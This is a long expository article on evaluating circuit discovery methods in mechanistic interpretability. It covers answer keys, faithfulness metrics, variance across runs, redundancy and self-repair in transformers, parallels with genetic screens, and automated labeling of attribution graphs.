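With the settings in the first column, ACDC beat both older methods the researchers adapted for comparison, one that learns a mask and one that ranks components by gradients. The researchers also found that all three methods were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted data.

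The best-known ACDC result comes from the Greater-Than task. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of them in the hand-built circuit, and found all five types of component that the circuit contains. By this standard it had no false hits, but it missed about three quarters of the circuit's 262 edges. The run also used the task's own metric, and ACDC's AUC with that metric was only 0.46 because its results were poor at other thresholds. Someone studying a new behaviour has no hand-built circuit to help them choose a threshold.

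### How good is the answer key?

A biologist can check a new screen in much the same way, by seeing whether it finds genes that earlier experiments have linked to the trait. If it fails to find a well-established gene, something went wrong. The check is bad at detecting false hits, though, because an unfamiliar gene could be a mistake or a discovery, and comparing it with earlier work cannot settle which. Giaever and colleagues found ten new genes for galactose use in yeast, and all ten would have looked like errors in a comparison with the textbook pathway.

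On the Docstring task, ACDC included one head, numbered 1.0, that was absent from the original eight-head circuit, and left out three that were in it. The researchers who built the original circuit had later added head 1.0 themselves because it improved performance. Conmy and colleagues concluded that two of the three omitted heads were irrelevant to the task on the prompts used, while the third played a supporting role and appeared in larger ACDC circuits.

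A search that exactly reproduced the 37-edge version of the hand-built circuit would have found a circuit that does not perform the task. The full model gives the right variable name a logit 0.48 higher on average than the wrong ones, but with only those 37 edges intact, the right name's logit is 1.6 lower. A 34-edge ACDC circuit that closely resembled the hand-built one did about as badly, with the right name 1.7 lower. In an ACDC circuit with 258 edges, the right name was 0.58 higher.

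Syed and colleagues used the same keys to test EAP. It had the highest AUC on two of the three language tasks, even though its scores agreed only weakly with the true effects of patching. A method can have a high AUC despite inaccurate scores because AUC depends mostly on ranking a few important edges above thousands that hardly matter. On IOI, only six edges outside the key had scores beyond ±0.25. EAP could be badly wrong about the relative sizes of small effects without lowering its AUC much.

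It is still odd that a rough approximation to patching matches the human-found circuits better than ACDC, which does the patching. ACDC may lose edges because each removal affects the next test. The human-found circuits may also be noisy enough to hide the difference, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that they are imperfect.

### Circuits planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid an unreliable answer key by building a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such models, one that computes, at each position in a list, the share of items so far that are the letter x, and one that reverses a list. ACDC performed poorly on both when it replaced activations with values from a different input, but perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

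Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the failure to the answer key. In the first model, one edge carries only each item's position. This value is the same for a given position in every list, so patching it in from another list changes nothing, and ACDC is right to drop the edge. Replacing the value with zero erases the position and breaks the model. The key included this edge, so it was correct only for patching with zeros. When Miller and colleagues wrote a key to match the patching method, all three algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

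Even for a network compiled from a known program, the correct circuit depends on what researchers substitute for the activations they remove. They first have to decide whether working out an item's position counts as part of the task. Compiled models are also much smaller than trained ones and have no spare parts that happen to help a little. A search method must score perfectly on compiled models, but a perfect score is weak evidence about its error rate on GPT-2.

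*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark, judges circuits by their performance rather than their resemblance to an answer key. Teams can test methods on a public test set, but a private one determines their leaderboard rank, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains that teams submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component. The benchmark then measures faithfulness at each size and calculates the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Teams therefore don't have to justify a single threshold, although anyone who wants one circuit to study must still choose one.

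The input-blending form of EAP-IG had the best average performance on the benchmark when it came out. Makou and colleagues found almost the reverse on a copying task. In all but their smallest model, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's had 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. They suggest that choosing edges separately by score can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. The two comparisons use different tasks and measures of success, so neither shows which method is better in general.

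### One circuit with many scores

A performance test doesn't require a known correct circuit for comparison, but its result depends on details that seem trivial. Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in any test of faithfulness, such as whether to replace whole components or single edges, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

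They then retested the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% in the original work. Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ignoring the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified. Some combinations put the score above 100%, and others put it below 0%, where the circuit rates the wrong name above the right one. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Such a circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, probably because it omits edges that reduce that lead.

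A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the averages are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, which gives a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, whereas Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

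The average also hides great variation between prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues consider this a serious problem because a circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others can look faithful on average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that extremely bad scores often result from how researchers define the measure rather than from a defect in the circuit. A score of 20,000% almost certainly reflects division by a number near zero, but that cannot explain why the circuit is also unfaithful on many ordinary prompts.

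Miller and colleagues treat the choice of method as dependent on the question. Replacing activations with zeros suits researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while replacing them with averages suits those who take that for granted and want to know how the network picks the right name. Researchers should therefore describe the replacement when they report a faithfulness score, much as yeast geneticists report the medium along with growth.

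### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues kept the method and task the same and changed only the words to see what would happen. The task requires only copying. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words as a distraction, and the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. For the corrupted version, they replaced the repeated five words with other random words.

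They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Within each band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Every band had 703 lower-case words with the same mix of lengths, so that rarer words would not also be longer. A fifth condition mixed all four bands. For each condition, they generated three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 hours of processor time.

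At first the circuits seemed to be specialised, because those from the same frequency band overlapped more than those from different bands in all five models. Circuits for rare words were also larger in every model except the smallest. In Pythia-1.4B, they had 3.2% of the edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common.

Changing the words' frequency affected the circuits much less than drawing new words from the same frequency band. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Even two circuits from the same band shared fewer than half of the edges that appeared in either, and using different bands lowered the overlap by only 0.019.

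The circuits still behaved much alike. On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. Circuits from the same band worked equally well on one another's prompts, even in Pythia-1.4B, where only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs. When the researchers copied the network's internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but do not compute different things.

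Edges shared by all five conditions were fairly stable, with 57–82% of them appearing in every run. They included much of the known copying mechanism, including previous token heads and induction heads. By themselves, these edges had only 14–71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, except in the smallest model. About 90% of the edges selected in only one condition appeared in just one run.

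One test is harder to interpret. The researchers say they added the edges unique to each band to the shared core, and found that the improvement on other bands was 81–97% as large as on the band the edges came from. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the edges' own band and 73 on the others. But in every model, the rise on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and in a separate breakdown, edges unique to one band account for almost none of that gap. The test may have added everything outside the core, including edges that several bands share, which would explain why the additions helped on other bands. The main conclusion still holds, because the tests of whole circuits on other bands do not depend on this step.

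Some differences between bands remained. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but its circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. This is plausible because on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the imbalance reversed in four of five models. Circuits transferred well between bands on that task too.

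Circuits had a small advantage on their own band, but it disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that the advantage was probably an artefact of ordinary patching. The result with zeros is weak evidence for this, because zeros reduced the larger models to near chance, leaving hardly any performance in which an advantage could show. When the researchers used averages instead of zeros, the advantage was not statistically significant either, but in Pythia-1.4B its estimated size relative to the variation was larger than with ordinary patching.

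### Would the test have noticed a real difference?

A study that finds no difference has to show that it could have found one. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with the first token of the prompt determining which rule applied. Under one rule the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads severely impaired copying but not answering from the table, while disabling MLP layers did the opposite, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

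The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is a good positive control, like including a gene with a known effect in a screen, and it shows that the procedure can detect two routes that are almost entirely separate. The procedure might still miss a subtler difference within one mechanism. It might also miss a difference that depends on token positions, because ACDC here kept or removed each edge at all positions together.

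Makou and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons could miss the problem. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every output of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. This method, called source-level evaluation in the study, lets information flow along many edges that the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues used it to test the edges shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B than when they kept only those edges.

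The 85-point figure comes from a deliberately incomplete circuit, so it is close to a worst case. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B were already about 88% accurate under the stricter test, which left little room for inflation. The stricter test also does not always lower the score, as Miller and colleagues' results on IOI show. But a badly incomplete set of edges can look nearly perfect under source-level evaluation, so a high score on that evaluation cannot confirm that a search chose the right edges.

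### Degeneracy, spandrels or noise

Makou and colleagues compare the variety of circuits to degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job. They separate three possible sources of that variety. The search may be unstable from run to run, several small circuits may account for the behaviour equally well, or the model itself may contain independent routes to the answer. They consider the first two well supported and the third unproven.

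Only the third is degeneracy in the biological sense, because it is a property of the organism, not the experiment. Their own results suggest that degeneracy is limited here. Removing a single circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than 0.5% for the others. If the model had a complete second route outside the circuit, it should have kept working. More likely, the circuits share an essential core and differ in which of many partly interchangeable edges they keep around it.

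The comparison with spandrels fits less well. An architectural spandrel is a by-product of how a church was built, and it is a visible part of the building. Makou and colleagues describe edges that appear in only one band's circuit as by-products of the extraction process. These edges exist in the network, but their apparent link to rare or common words comes mainly from how they were extracted. A closer parallel is a hit that appears in one run of an RNA-interference screen and disappears in the next, which biologists would call noise.

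Much of the disagreement between circuits comes from edges near the threshold. When Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by EAP-IG, the edges shared by every band fell well inside the cut-off, while those unique to one band tended to fall at or beyond it.

### Treating a circuit as an estimate

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, describes this in ordinary statistical terms. Researchers want to know how important each edge is over all prompts of a certain kind, but they can only measure it on a sample:

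ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(e)

where s<sub>i</sub>(e) is the score of edge e on prompt i and n is the number of prompts. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose an edge's true score is 0.011, the threshold is 0.010, and σ is 0.05. With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.005, so the edge passes in about 58% of repeats. With 1,600 prompts it passes in about 79%. An edge with a true score of 0.1 would pass virtually every time. Even a perfectly deterministic network therefore produces different circuits from different samples.

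Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers seldom report uncertainty for their circuits, and found that scores from gradient-based methods vary greatly between inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes two ways that circuits found by EAP-IG change. They change when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind, and the paper introduces a modified method, CEAP, that substantially reduces this variation and has a theoretical guarantee. They also change when researchers rephrase the prompts, which the paper attributes to the model using different circuits for different sentence templates.

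More data would help if the first explanation is right, but not if the model really uses different circuits for different templates. In that case, no single circuit may cover a task that people can phrase in countless ways. The copying study is a reason for caution about this second explanation, because its circuits differed without doing different things. The useful test is whether a circuit found on one template still works on another.

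Another problem, which unlimited data would not solve, is that many explanations can fit the same network equally well. In other work from 2025, which Makou and colleagues summarise, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every possible explanation of each. They found many circuits that reproduced a network without error, several interpretations for a single circuit, and several algorithms that all passed the usual causal tests. The number grew rapidly with the size of the network. A search could therefore return the same circuit every time even though many others were equally good, perhaps only because of the order in which it tested the edges. Nobody can list every explanation for a large language model, so how far this problem extends is unknown, but the Pythia results suggest that it is not limited to very small networks.

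### What a guarantee covers

Since early 2026, researchers have tried to replace some of this uncertainty with proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers, programs that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region instead of testing a sample. Its methods can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a region of inputs, that it still agrees when the replacement activations vary within a range, or that it has no unnecessary parts, by one of several definitions of minimality.

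The second guarantee addresses part of Miller and colleagues' complaint, since the result no longer depends on a particular replacement value. The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* use vision models, where a small region around a picture contains many similar pictures. Text is less convenient because two sentences that differ by one word can be far apart in the network's numerical encoding, with no real sentence between them.

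*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead makes the search more stable, with a technique called randomized smoothing. The method works with any search algorithm. It starts with a set of examples of one concept, such as pictures of the same kind of object, and considers the circuits the algorithm would return for many randomly altered versions of that set. Whether a component is included in the final circuit depends on how often the algorithm selects it. If the algorithm selects a component far more often than it leaves it out, changing a few of the original examples cannot reverse the decision to include it, and the method proves how large a change would still leave the decision the same.

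Smoothing guarantees that a result is repeatable, but the result can still be wrong. If the underlying algorithm makes the same mistake on nearly every altered set, smoothing will certify that mistake. Proving that a circuit agrees with the model over a region also does not rule out a different circuit that agrees equally well.

### Borrowing the remedies of screening

After disappointments like the HIV lists, biologists relied on a few standard precautions. They repeated screens, tested each hit with several pieces of RNA that matched different stretches of the same gene, and tried to estimate how many hits were false. Most of these have some counterpart in circuit discovery:

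| Precaution in a screen | Counterpart in circuit discovery | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates | Repeat the search on fresh prompts and keep edges that most runs select | Expensive with ACDC |
| Independent reagents | Change the corrupted prompts, the replacement value or the algorithm | May change the question as well |
| Positive control | Compiled models, or models trained to use known routes | Small and artificial |
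| Negative control | Random circuits of equal size, or networks with shuffled weights | Researchers seldom turn the result into an error rate |

Of the methods biologists use to catch false hits in screens, running replicates transfers best to circuit discovery. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Keeping only the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Teams in the BlackboxNLP competition also did well by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

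The use of independent reagents is harder to match in circuit discovery. Two pieces of RNA aimed at the same gene have different accidental targets, so if both produce the same effect, the gene itself is probably responsible. Patching has no accidental targets, because it changes only the activation the researcher chose. The risk is instead that the replacement value differs from the original in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Testing several sets of corrupted prompts would help to expose such differences. But two replacements can also give different results because they define the task differently, as with the positions in the compiled model, so an edge that fails one test is not necessarily a false hit.

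Error rates are the weakest point. The control cells in the Perturb-seq screen give a rough estimate of how many hits might be due to chance. Circuit researchers have what they need to make a similar estimate. Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and all 75 did better. This shows that the circuits are not worthless as a whole, but it does not show what share of the edges in each circuit is worthless.

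Conmy and colleagues came closer by running their searches on networks with shuffled weights, which have no learned circuit to find. In some settings, the two older methods still improved their scores on these networks, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist. The comparison used curves of divergence against circuit size. Counting how many edges pass the same threshold in a trained and a shuffled network would come closer to a biologist's false discovery rate. The estimate would still be rough, because shuffling also changes how strongly every edge affects the output.

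## Redundant parts and combined knockouts

Repeating a search removes edges that passed by chance, but it cannot recover a part that the search misses every time. Redundant parts are especially easy to miss, because the others can still perform the function of the one removed.

### When either part is enough

Suppose two parts of a network contribute a and b to a readout of min(a + b, 1). Each contributes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Removing either part leaves the readout at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. A screen that removes one part at a time misses both, although the behaviour depends entirely on the pair.

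EAP misses them too, because the readout is saturated at a + b = 2, so the gradient is zero for both parts. ACDC drops whichever part it tests first and keeps the other, so it returns a circuit that works perfectly but contains only half of the mechanism. Makou and colleagues suggest that arbitrary choices like this help explain why repeated searches disagree. A learned mask has the same weakness, since training rewards dropping any unnecessary edge.

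Patching in the other direction finds both parts. Putting the clean value of a into a corrupted run raises the readout from 0 to 1, and so does putting in the clean value of b. But this test fails when the readout needs both parts, as with the product ab. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 2025 work by Hang Chen and colleagues therefore combines the two directions. Genetics has no real equivalent of restoring one part in a corrupted run, because a cell with every gene disabled is dead and restoring one gene will not revive it.

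| Test | Change when the readout is min(a + b, 1) | Change when the readout is ab |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | 0 | −1 |
| EAP score of one part | 0 | −1 |
| EAP-IG score of one part, with many steps | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Restore one part in a corrupted run | +1 | 0 |
| Remove both parts | −1 | −1 |

EAP-IG gives every part the same score, so it finds both pairs but cannot tell redundancy from cooperation.

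### A score for pairs

Geneticists look for redundancy by disabling two genes in the same cell and comparing its growth with what they would expect if the two losses were unrelated. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, did this for most pairs of yeast genes. Their interaction score is

ε<sub>ij</sub> = f<sub>ij</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>f<sub>j</sub>

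where f<sub>i</sub> and f<sub>j</sub> are the fitness of the two single mutants relative to normal yeast, and f<sub>ij</sub> is the fitness of the double mutant. If one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 and the other to 0.8, the expected value for the double mutant is 0.72. Actual growth of 0.40 gives a score of −0.32, a negative interaction. Growth of 0.80 gives +0.08, a positive interaction, because the double mutant does no worse than the weaker single one.

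Contributions to a logit add up, so the natural version for a network adds the single effects instead of multiplying them:

I<sub>ij</sub> = L<sub>ij</sub> − L<sub>i</sub> − L<sub>j</sub> + L

L is the readout of the full network, and the subscripts show which parts are missing. The redundant pair scores 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The cooperating pair scores 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, because removing the second part does not lower the readout further. Gong and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign because they measure damage.

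The score depends on the scale of the readout. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and nothing else contributes. The difference is 4 with both heads, 2 with one and 0 with neither, so the score is zero and the heads are independent. If researchers instead measure the probability of choosing the right name over the wrong one, the values are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. The score is 0.50 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.98 = −0.28, which makes the two independent heads look redundant.

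A pair can also interact differently depending on the readout. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes a study by van Wageningen and colleagues, who measured gene activity in yeast strains lacking one or two signalling enzymes. In the most common type of interaction they found, the two deletions combined differently for different genes. A logit difference would hide this variation because it reduces the whole output to one number.

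### Twenty-three million double mutants

Costanzo and colleagues built their map by using an automated system to cross yeast strains carrying one mutation with arrays of strains carrying another, then measuring the size of the colonies. They could not delete essential genes, so they used versions that fail as the temperature rises and grew the yeast at a temperature where these versions still partly worked.

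The researchers made about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. Those genes form only 14.7 million pairs, so the researchers must have tested many pairs more than once, for example with different mutations of the same gene. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. The average gene interacted negatively with about 2% of the genes tested and positively with about 1%. With so many tests, a 5% significance level would let through more than a million results by chance, so for most analyses they also required a score beyond ±0.08.

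The most extreme negative interactions are synthetic lethal, meaning yeast survives losing either gene but not both. The supplement to *A global genetic interaction network* estimates about 10,000 such pairs among the nonessential genes, counting scores below −0.35. A screen of single deletions cannot reveal any of these pairs.

Duplicate genes are the simplest case. Yeast has two genes for Hsp90, a protein that controls many signalling pathways. To find out what depends on it, Costanzo and colleagues used a strain with one gene missing and the other weakened. This strain's interactions covered one of the widest ranges of functions in the map.

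Testing every pair of gene deletions can still miss redundancy in families of three or more genes. If any of three genes can do a job, deleting two still leaves one, so every pair has an interaction score of zero. Genes for one class of transporter proteins, which belong to families with interchangeable members, had fewer interactions than other genes.

A negative score also does not prove that one gene can replace another. *Commensurate distances and similar motifs in genetic congruence and protein interaction networks* notes that interacting genes may act in parallel pathways that compensate for each other or in the same essential process. In the yeast map, 63% of the gene pairs whose proteins belong to the same essential complex had negative interactions. These proteins probably do different jobs, and the cell can tolerate the weakening of one but not both. Patching is less prone to this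 ambiguity because it usually replaces a component's whole contribution instead of weakening it.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered redundancy in the IOI circuit while checking whether they had overlooked any name mover heads. They knocked out all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with those heads knocked out, they found other heads supplying the right name and labelled the eight with the largest direct effect as backups. In the intact network, four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the subject.

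Gong and colleagues measured how the backups respond when the three name movers are removed. In their version of the experiment, the removal reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, which reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately. A search that tests heads one at a time would therefore miss nearly half of the joint effect.

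Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They gave the model factual prompts and compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the loss from replacing that layer's output. Without compensation, the loss should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose information they use, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In the examples they studied closely, removing one attention layer increased the contribution of a single later attention layer and hardly changed the others.

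In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

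Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components read a partial answer from the residual stream and add whatever is still missing. As evidence, some backup heads move names in ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI when they receive the input that the name movers normally read. However, other components don't seem to compensate when previous token and induction heads are removed, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal. The lack of compensation is consistent with the copying task that Makou and colleagues studied, where removing one circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero.

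### Compensation without a spare part

Some self-repair involves no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change when no other component responds:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

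S′ is the factor after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss. They roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the figure is best treated only as a sign that the effect is substantial.

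Compensation can also come from a later component that partly cancels what an earlier component writes. Suppose the earlier component adds 1 to a logit and the later one responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. Removing the earlier component also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The two negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit work this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on that task to them. They attend less to the right name once the name movers are removed, whereas backup heads attend to it more.

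This cancellation can look like redundancy in an interaction score. Removing the earlier part leaves 0, removing the later part leaves 1, and removing both leaves 0, so the score is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. The single removals distinguish the two, because removing the later part raises the readout, while removing a true backup would leave it unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit searches can work despite considerable self-repair, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still pass the threshold when compensation hides part of their effect. This may be enough for a search to find the name movers, but it does not help find the backups, which have little effect when removed from an intact network. Searches that cut single edges have another advantage in finding name movers. If only the edge from a name mover to the output is cut, later heads still receive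 its normal output and do not compensate.

### The cost of testing combinations

A set of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges and therefore about 512 million pairs of edges, so testing every pair takes about 16,000 times as many tests as testing every edge singly. At 100 forward passes per second, testing each edge once on one prompt takes just over five minutes, and testing each pair takes 59 days. Testing all of the roughly 5.5 trillion combinations of three edges would take around 1,700 years.

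The search is more practical with coarser parts such as attention heads. The 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, far fewer than Costanzo and colleagues tested in yeast. But knocking out heads in pairs would not fully reveal the IOI backups, because three name movers and eight backups can all contribute the same name.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call completeness. If researchers remove any subset of a circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full network, the two should still perform alike. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers built subsets one part at a time to make the difference as large as possible, the circuit and the network differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The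 hand-built circuit is therefore incomplete, even though it includes the backups. Most of the subsets found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

### Starting from a known circuit

Gong and colleagues avoid testing all combinations by starting from parts that researchers have already identified. They remove this known set S, then test how much more each remaining part u matters without it:

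growth of u = E(effect of removing u when S is absent) − E(effect of removing u when S is present)

E measures the size of the change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens that the intact network considers likely. In the min(a + b, 1) example, if S contains only the first part, removing the second has no effect while S is present and a large effect once S is removed. For the IOI task, S is the three name movers, which leaves 141 heads. Each head needs two evaluations, and all the heads share two more, for a total of 284. Gong and colleagues start with three parts missing, but their method is otherwise similar to that of Costanzo and colleagues, who crossed each chosen mutant with a whole array of others.

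The method ranked the eight documented backups well above most other heads, with an AUC of 0.94. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact network gave 0.60, and EAP-IG gave 0.58. EAP-IG would give a completely dormant backup a score of zero, because the backup's output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them caused similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the method does not simply detect heads that matter in any damaged network.

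The comparison with older methods is somewhat unfair, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their effects after the same knockout. A better test is whether the heads the method selects cause the repair. Holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs lowered the damaged network's logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

The evidence beyond the IOI backups is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated text always worked better than adding random heads, but it beat adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also needs a known set of heads to remove, so it extends a circuit that another search has found.

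### Heads that share a job

Several parts may share one job, so that none has a large effect by itself. Gu and colleagues consider the S-inhibition heads an example, which would explain why a strict EAP search discards some of them. Their hybrid of EAP and a learned mask kept all four heads with about 94% of the network's edges removed, and its circuit had a logit difference of 3.42, compared with 3.13 for EAP.

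The advantage may come from training the mask's values jointly. However, Wang and colleagues had found all four heads by patching each one's path to the name movers separately, so EAP may have missed some of them because its linear estimate was poor, not because it tested them one at a time. Gu and colleagues did not measure interactions between the heads, and they tested only one task in one model.

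### What the layers already settle

Geneticists also use double mutants to infer which of two genes acts first. If losing gene A makes substance X build up, losing gene B makes substance Y build up, and losing both makes only X build up, then gene A probably acts first. Biologists used this reasoning to order the steps by which yeast secretes proteins.

Because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, a head can influence only later layers, and heads in the same layer cannot influence one another. Researchers still have to test whether a particular head affects a later one, but they can do so by patching the path between them, without a double knockout. Combined patches are therefore mainly useful for detecting redundancy and cooperation.

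The order of the layers also limits how a backup can work, because only a head in a later layer than the name movers can change its output when they are missing. A head in the same layer or an earlier one can compensate only with the output it was already producing.

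## Naming what the search finds

A circuit from ACDC or EAP is a list of connections between numbered parts. For the IOI task, the list might include an edge from head 7.3 to the query input of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues had shown by experiment that head 7.3 is an S-inhibition head and head 9.9 a name mover, but the algorithms return only the numbers. If nobody has studied a behaviour by hand, then after the search researchers still have to work out what each part does.

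Attribution graphs are easier to label because people can read the texts on which a feature is most active. If those texts all mention Houston, Dallas or Austin, the feature probably represents something about Texas. Researchers then group features with similar meanings into supernodes. But labelling has become the slow step. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, one person working full time would have needed six months to a year to label the 1,000 Wikipedia graphs in their search.

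### Describing features, then grouping them

Patel and colleagues left all the labeling to GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. It writes a short description of each feature based on five texts that strongly activate the feature and the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The instructions distinguish features that represent a thing ("Texas") from those that promote it as the next word ("say Texas").

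The model then groups the descriptions in three stages. It first proposes named supernodes based on the 50 most influential features, the prompt and the network's three most likely next tokens. Next it takes the remaining features 50 at a time and adds each one to a supernode or leaves it out, occasionally starting a new supernode. Finally it reviews the supernodes, merging equivalent ones, moving misplaced features and dropping those that have little to do with the prompt. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585.

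The researchers compared the results with human work on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. Another model wrote a summary of each supernode, and a judge model took two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick the feature description out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In text detection, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
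|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 49 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's large lead over people in feature detection comes partly from the test's design. The pipeline groups features by their descriptions, and the test measures whether a description matches a summary of the group's descriptions. People may group features for other reasons, such as how they connect in the graph. The wrong answers also come from features that the grouping left out. The pipeline tends to leave out features for grammar and punctuation, so its wrong answers are easy to tell apart from the grouped features. Text detection is the fairer test, and on it the pipeline and people score about equally. With two other judge models, people scored slightly higher.

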